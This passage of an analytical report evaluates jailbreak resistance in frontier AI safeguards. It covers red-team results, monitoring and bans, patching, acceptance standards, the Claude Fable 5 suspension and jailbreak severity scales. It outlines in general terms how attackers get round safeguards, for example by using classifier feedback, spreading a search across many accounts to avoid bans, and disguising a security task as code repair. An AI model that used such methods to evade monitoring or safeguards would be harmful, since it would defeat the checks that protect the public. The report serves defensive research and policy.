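| Effort | At least 60,000 attempts | Often hours per jailbreak |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

The kind of task might explain the difference, but the area of misuse cannot, because both testers covered cyber. A long task gives the safeguards many chances to intervene, which should make it harder to complete. But each step of a long task may look like ordinary security work, whereas half of FAR.AI's requests were openly malicious.

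AISI and FAR.AI also attacked different versions. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported, and some of FAR.AI's variants might have worked on an earlier version. But AISI kept finding jailbreaks after earlier rounds of fixes and expected further red-teaming to find similar ones, so the fixes alone are unlikely to explain why FAR.AI found nothing.

AISI's access probably made a large difference. In ordinary use, an attacker whose prompt fails may see only a refusal. AISI's testers could see the classifiers' labels for the prompt and the monitor's reasoning about it, so their position was closer to the example in which feedback cuts 100,000 combinations to 50 tries. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the live labels. They might need much longer than a few hours, but nobody has published a test of how much longer.

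Human skill may have mattered as well. OpenAI ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of computer security tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, nearly matching the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the initial safeguards on, it solved 10.0%. AISI's experts, by contrast, often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and some of these jailbreaks supported long tasks.

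The safeguards may have differed between those two searches, and OpenAI's program may not have had the same information as AISI. But the contrast fits what Nasr and colleagues found on selected scenarios, where their automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An automated search may therefore miss attacks that skilled people would find, even with a large computing budget.

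The same disagreement had arisen over the previous model. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final fix. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak on that model either. The same pattern on two models in a row makes it less likely that FAR.AI was just unlucky in its choice of variants.

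Testers could separate the remaining explanations by changing one condition at a time. If AISI attacked the released version through an ordinary account, the result would show how much its special access had helped. Running FAR.AI's 1,500 variants on the versions that AISI broke would show how much the fixes had mattered. For now, FAR.AI's zero is good evidence that known techniques no longer work easily on GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that the model can withstand experts.

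### Detecting an attack while it is under way

Developers can adapt too, and a long search gives them time to notice it. Davies reports that AISI's automated search triggered many flags, although individual interactions were hard to defend against. AISI therefore recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests.

A developer could identify an attacker with far more confidence from the whole account than from any single request. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary requests, the rate Anthropic reported for its newest classifier system, a legitimate user who sends 1,000 requests will trigger an average of 0.5 flags. If the flags are independent, the chance that this user triggers ten or more is below one in a billion. An attacker whose prompts trigger a flag half the time will reach ten after about 20 requests.

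In practice, false alarms are not independent. A security researcher or virologist may trigger dozens in a day of legitimate work, so a limit of ten flags would shut out some of the people who benefit most from the model. Attackers can also spread a search over many accounts. If a search triggers 10,000 flags and each account is banned after ten, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts. This would stop most individuals but perhaps not a well-funded group.

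Detection is also less useful against a quick search. At the 114 requests per hour that participants averaged in one of Anthropic's bounties, an attacker would send fewer than 700 requests in six hours. That is still enough to trigger a ban under a strict limit. But whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and the people who use it may trigger few flags or none.

OpenAI already acts against accounts that reach a certain level of risk in its monitoring systems. It may review them more closely, restrict what they can do, or suspend or ban them. Businesses that use the API can label their traffic by end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI calls this kind of enforcement "a coarse tool" because it also catches some defensive work.

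There is little public evidence about how well monitoring and bans work. OpenAI describes its process but does not report how many attackers it caught, how quickly, or how many returned under another name. AISI bases its recommendation on the number of flags its search triggered, not on a trial in which monitoring stopped the search. To measure how much bans delay an attacker, a developer could have red-teamers use ordinary accounts, enforce its normal rules against them, and publish how many accounts they lost before they succeeded.

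### Patching a jailbreak after someone finds it

There is better evidence that patching individual jailbreaks works. After OpenAI used the best jailbreak from its automated search to improve the safeguards, the share of CyberGym tasks that could be completed with that jailbreak fell from 10.0% to zero. The *Rapid Response* experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that a good patch can also stop close variants. But AISI repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that such patches can leave enough weaknesses for an expert to find another jailbreak.

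A speaker in *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk published by FAR.AI, also favoured fixing jailbreaks quickly over trying to prevent them forever. The developer tries to ensure that each jailbreak stops working before an attacker can finish a harmful project. A project of several months would then require several jailbreaks, but an attacker who needs only a few answers might finish before the developer notices.

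The approach also depends on developers hearing about jailbreaks. In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

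The time AISI's red-teamers needed rose from minutes to hours, which suggests that sustained work on safeguards slows down attackers who adapt. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also reported this rise in December 2025. The red-teamers again needed hours for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This might mean that progress has slowed, but AISI may have had better access or better methods by then, so the times are not directly comparable.

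### Why a patch makes earlier counts unreliable

A count of universal jailbreaks applies only to the version of the safeguard that was tested. After a patch, the count may be too high or too low. If one fix blocked hundreds of similar variants, for example, the old count would be far too high.

Updates can also create weaknesses. After researchers adjusted the detector MTK to catch a class of attack it had missed, it became worse at catching most other attacks on one model. Developers also loosen safeguards on purpose when the safeguards block too many legitimate requests, which could let through attacks that failed before. OpenAI made the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately cautious, and they block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI plans to reduce their effect on legitimate users.

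OpenAI's tests of refusal training, without the outer filters, show changes in both directions between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test of the model without outer filters | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, severe biology requests | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals, harmless biology requests | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Unsafe answers, cyber requests from real use | 7.2% | 1.9% |

The newer model was safer on cyber requests but slightly less safe on severe biology requests, and it refused far fewer harmless requests. A tester who assumed it was at least as safe everywhere would have been wrong about this layer in biology, although the outer filters may have made up for the loss.

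A model's name may not identify which version someone tested. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The two versions had the same safeguards, but refusal training is part of the model and can differ between versions. FAR.AI's result applies to the July version accessed through the API.

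By December, GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's most capable model. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A universal cyber jailbreak on GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore do more harm, and neither of the summer's results shows how hard it would be to find one.

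Repeating the old test on a new version does not fully solve the problem, because developers have already seen the details of FAR.AI's successful attacks. If FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 variants on an updated Grok 4.5 and found no universal ones, SpaceXAI might have fixed the underlying weaknesses or merely trained the safeguards to recognise those variants. FAR.AI could tell the difference by drawing new variants, adding techniques the developers had not seen, and then letting red-teamers revise the attacks that nearly worked.

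## What safeguards are required to withstand before they are accepted

Developers, testers and governments judge safeguards by different standards, and a safeguard that meets one may fail another. Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test, and red-teamers found no universal jailbreak before its launch. In June 2026 the US government still forced the model offline for almost three weeks because of a bypass that, on the public evidence, was far from universal.

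| Bar | Who sets it | What the safeguard must do | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published list of attacks | FAR.AI, in its Minimal Standard | Resist the listed techniques and their combinations | The developer has probably matched common practice |
| No universal jailbreak within a stated effort | Developers, in their launch tests | Hold out against red-teamers for some number of hours or requests | Similar people rarely succeed with similar effort |
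| A minimum cost or time | A developer or government could; FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute already take the measurements | Make the cheapest or fastest successful attack exceed a stated figure | Attackers below that budget usually fail |
| A safety case | The developer, ideally with an outside reviewer | Keep the expected harm below a stated level | The risk is acceptable if the assumptions hold |

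Developers also decide for themselves when a model needs strong safeguards. All members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, have published frameworks that set capability thresholds, and they test their models against those thresholds. They add safeguards once a model could enable serious harm without them, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

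### Passing the Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues published the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, with their leaderboard. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The list contains the 67 primitives from FAR.AI's test.

Other developers already run defences that stop these attacks and have described them publicly, so a developer that fails has left open a weakness it could have closed with known methods. Passing does not show that a model can withstand attacks outside the list, and Timm and colleagues say that it does not guarantee a secure model.

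Another gap in FAR.AI's test is that its threshold excludes jailbreaks that work on 70% of requests, so a model could be vulnerable to hundreds of them and still have a count of zero universal jailbreaks. With three independent tries per question, someone using one of these jailbreaks would have a 58% chance of getting answers to all 20 questions in a project.

The bar also depends on current industry practice. FAR.AI justifies it by pointing to defences in current products, so the same reasoning would support a much lower bar if every developer had weak safeguards. Timm and colleagues plan to revise the standard as attacks and defences improve. They write that developers can meet it simply by adopting best practice, but they also attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic deployed its first classifiers of this kind in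 May 2025, and OpenAI deployed its layered defences in July 2025. A developer that starts now knows what to build but may still need months to make it work.

The argument for a common minimum standard is that an attacker refused by one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the least secure frontier models that attackers can access. If so, one company's strong safeguards protect the public only to the extent that its model can do things that weakly guarded models cannot.

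### Holding out for a stated effort

OpenAI and Anthropic have treated launch tests as one input to the release decision rather than a strict pass mark. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Anthropic released Fable 5 while the institute's team was still extending a partial universal jailbreak.

To use such a test as an acceptance standard, a developer would have to set in advance the hours, the testers' skills and access, the definition of success, and what happens after a failure. If red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 1,000 hours, a 1,000-hour test has a 37% chance of finding none. If the developer patches each jailbreak and restarts the test, but the patches do not lower the rate, the chance of at least one clean run in five attempts is 90%. Reporting only that clean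 run would make the safeguard look much stronger than it is.

A developer can avoid this by reporting every round of testing, as OpenAI did in outline for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can then see whether each round took the testers longer than the one before.

### Setting a minimum price

Few developers expect to stop every attacker, so requiring a minimum cost to break a safeguard would fit its purpose better than counting the attacks it blocks. The developer or a regulator would set that minimum above what the attackers of concern could spend. FAR.AI measures cost but sets no minimum, and its bound of $14,200 for the strongest models mostly reflects how long it searched.

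By the rule of three, a tester who pays the same per try as an attacker must spend about three times the average cost they want to certify. Showing that random search for a jailbreak costs at least $1 million on average would therefore take about $3 million.

A fixed dollar threshold would also become easier or harder to meet as model prices change. FAR.AI's estimate depends on what developers charge for using their models, so halving those prices would halve the estimated cost of an attack even if the safeguard stayed the same. Attackers can also share the cost. If 100 people split a $14,200 search, each pays $142. A threshold set in hours of expert work would not depend on prices, but attackers could still divide the work.

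### Making a safety case

A safety case uses the test results in an argument about harm. Timm and colleagues think a full safety case requires deep risk modelling, stringent testing and a comprehensive approach to security, which is why FAR.AI settled for a minimum. The developer has to say who might attack, how many attackers could get past the safeguards, how quickly it would notice, and what it would do then.

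To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 people a year try to misuse a model for a certain kind of attack, and 5% of them, or ten people, can find or obtain a universal jailbreak. Monitoring stops 60% of those ten, leaving four, and the developer patches the jailbreak before three of the four have finished. If the model's help gives the remaining person a 2% chance of causing harm they could not have caused otherwise, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years.

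| Change to the assumptions | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Monitoring stops 20% of attackers instead of 60% | 0.04 |
| Patches come too late to stop anyone | 0.08 |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak, so half of the attackers have one | 0.20 |

Publication matters most in this example because it removes the need for skill. A developer making this case would have to show that it could find and patch a published jailbreak within days. Red-teaming hours alone would not be enough, because they are mainly relevant to the 5%.

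The method's weakness is that several of its inputs are hard to measure. Developers can test how often their monitoring catches red-teamers, but nobody can count the people who would attempt a rare kind of attack. If a developer reports its inputs and not just a pass or fail, an outside reviewer can still check whether the conclusion holds when the doubtful inputs are several times worse.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

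The US government applied none of these four bars when it acted against Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs these events from press reports. The researchers reportedly presented a security exercise as ordinary code repair, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

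On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered people abroad and non-citizens in the United States, including Anthropic staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nolan writes that the government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

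The two sides describe that day differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Other officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

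Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Amazon had reported that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the demonstration task to eight less capable models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from another company, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

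Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier against the technique. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI verified the new classifier's block rate of over 99%, a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

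Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back first, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. For Mythos 5 users, the government evidently relied more on controlling access than on resistance to jailbreaks.

### Whether a narrow bypass should outweigh the absence of a universal one

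Anthropic defended itself with two separate arguments. In the calls on 12 June, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, meaning it unlocked little else. By the end of the month, the company argued that the bypass was minor, meaning that even the behaviour it unlocked was not dangerous. Anthropic's post distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones.

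The narrowness of a jailbreak is, on its own, a weak defence of the safeguard it bypasses. An attacker may need only one unknown flaw in a widely used program, and a way to exploit it, to attack many targets. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly warn in AI Frontiers that limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous.

The government can add that it was weighing a confirmed bypass against a search that had found no universal jailbreak. The testers had apparently missed the route that Amazon found within days of the launch. Officials could not have known on 12 June how much else the bypass would open, and the reassurance came from a company with an obvious interest in keeping its product available. A suspension can be lifted within weeks, but nobody can take back an exploit once it has spread.

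Anthropic's better argument is that the suspension took almost no capability away from attackers. If eight other models could produce the same demonstration, attackers could still get it, while Fable 5's users lost a model they relied on for legitimate work. Anthropic also expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones in any model, so if a government suspended a model for each of them, no model would stay available for long.

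Outside commentators mostly took Anthropic's side. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage companies from telling the government about their models. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but conceded that it knew very little about the details.

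On the published evidence, Anthropic was right about this bypass, and the comparison with weaker models is the deciding evidence. If Fable 5 had found a serious flaw that no other model could find, the absence of a universal jailbreak would have been a poor reason to leave the model online. The government had some reason to be cautious until someone made the comparison, but running one task on eight models should not take two weeks. However, nearly all of the technical evidence, including the account of CAISI's opinion, comes from Anthropic.

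An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk as Mythos because they were less capable, and that future models above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. This threshold would be based on capability, and the official did not say how robust such a model's safeguards would have to be. Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks.

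### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic argued that governments and developers had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak calls for action. It began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early version, which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a significant acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. If only some of the outputs work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the score falls.
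- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

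The sum of the scores determines a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other properties. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would presumably have been rated CJS-0.

Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with another. Anthropic concedes part of the government's argument with the first example, because it applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The rule against lowering a level also makes it harder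 for a developer to play down an embarrassing finding, although the developer could still give it low scores on the axes.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the harm by some factor. For example, if the harm is roughly what one attacker gains multiplied by the number of attackers who can use the technique, then the logarithm of the harm is the sum of the logarithms of those two quantities. But Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit" and gives no evidence that a point on one axis is worth the same as a point on another. If a jailbreak scored one point lower on capability gain and one point higher on discoverability, its total would stay the same, but the danger might change.

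Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used software logging component, to illustrate how capability gain depends on the attacker's alternatives. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model could find it, the gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbreak led a model to find the same flaw today, the gain would be zero and the level CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

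Because this baseline moves, a developer's severe jailbreaks can become minor ones without any repair when other tools catch up. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, every jailbreak of other models that gives access to the same abilities may lose points. This is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing these would do little to stop attackers. As a bar for accepting safeguards, however, it would let the developer with the weakest safeguards lower the requirement for everyone, which FAR.AI's common floor is meant to prevent.

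The scale guides how urgently a developer should respond to a jailbreak and does not set a condition for launch. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. A developer could make the scale a launch condition by pledging, for example, not to release a model with a known, unfixed jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above.

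### What the Frontier Model Forum kept and changed

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyber jailbreaks. The framework keeps Anthropic's basic design, including the four properties and the moving baseline. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write the new one.

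| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and capability scope, which measure severity |
| How soon it becomes a problem | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which measure likelihood |
| Capability gain | 0 to 4; the top score requires expert-level help | 0 to 3; the top score requires abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
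| Combined result | Sum gives CJS-0 to CJS-4, which graders may raise | Severity and likelihood add up to a rating from low to critical |
| Role of capability gain | A zero ends the scoring | Acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest |

Scoring a jailbreak's severity and likelihood separately is useful because the two call for different responses. The developer has time for a thorough repair if a severe jailbreak is hard to find, but may need a crude block the same day if it is already public. A single combined score can hide which case the developer faces unless the separate scores are published with it.

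In an example from Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic gives an attacker little advantage, because such attacks are already for sale. The jailbreak can score higher if the model produces a better attack than the attacker could buy. A score of zero means that ordinary platform rules and security ratings are enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that the developer should ignore it.

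To get the top score for scope, a jailbreak must work without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. This is much less demanding than universality, since a jailbreak could get the top score and still fail in many other categories.

Developers should not yet rely on the ratings. The Forum itself advises against doing so while it collects comments, which are due by 21 December 2026. It also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. A useful trial would have several people score the same jailbreaks independently. If their ratings often differed by a whole level, the framework would not settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5.

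### Objections to scoring

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, compares the jailbreak scales with CVSS, the scoring system that has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for almost two decades. Organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although a score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a method that considers such facts. The jailbreak scales estimate how easily someone could use a technique, but not how many people are using it, so they could mislead developers in the same way.

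The newsletter also objects that a score for the technique leaves out what the model can access. The same jailbreak is a far smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's production systems. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. A developer that serves thousands of customers still needs one ranking to decide what to patch first. The objection applies most strongly to customers who would use that ranking to measure their own risk.

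Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS draft, but point out that developers now grade jailbreaks themselves, often with rubrics that outsiders cannot see. They add that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood testing. They want developers to publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they favour an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them and notify every affected company.

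Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body, such as the security organisation OWASP, to host the scale. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project.

Rival formulas can rank the same jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI, uses this one:

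Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three quantities are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects that the jailbreak affects, and fidelity is an average score for its output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject but only on one model would score 6.65. 0DIN's formula has no term for capability gain, so Anthropic's scale could easily rank the second jailbreak higher if that one model were the most capable in the world and the others were of little use to an attacker.

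### Why no bar requires a fixed number of classes

FAR.AI's standard comes closest to giving a number of attack classes that a safeguard must block. Version 1.0 lists 67 primitives, but that count applies only to that version of its catalogue. The standard also covers combinations of primitives, so blocking each one separately is not enough to meet it.

When a test measures how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, red-teamers may use any class of attack, and the safeguard fails if one attack succeeds. Whether it meets a minimum-effort requirement depends on the easiest attack that still works, so blocking every class except the easiest would not increase the effort needed.

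A safety case can succeed even if the safeguard fails to block one class of attack. If the attack takes rare skill, or triggers so many alarms that monitoring usually stops it, the developer may reasonably work on other problems. A safeguard that blocks every known class could still fail the safety case if the developer has no way to notice a new one. The severity scales measure how many tasks a jailbreak unlocks, not how many classes a safeguard blocks.

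There may also be a mathematical reason why no number of blocked attack classes is enough. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. It presumably applies only to systems that answer useful questions, because a filter that refuses everything blocks every attack.

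Resilient Cyber takes the proof to mean that jailbreaks are a permanent feature of AI systems. No one can therefore certify that a model is jailbreak-proof, however many attack classes its developer has blocked. But proving that a successful prompt exists does not establish how long an attacker would need to find it, and developers can still try to make that time longer.
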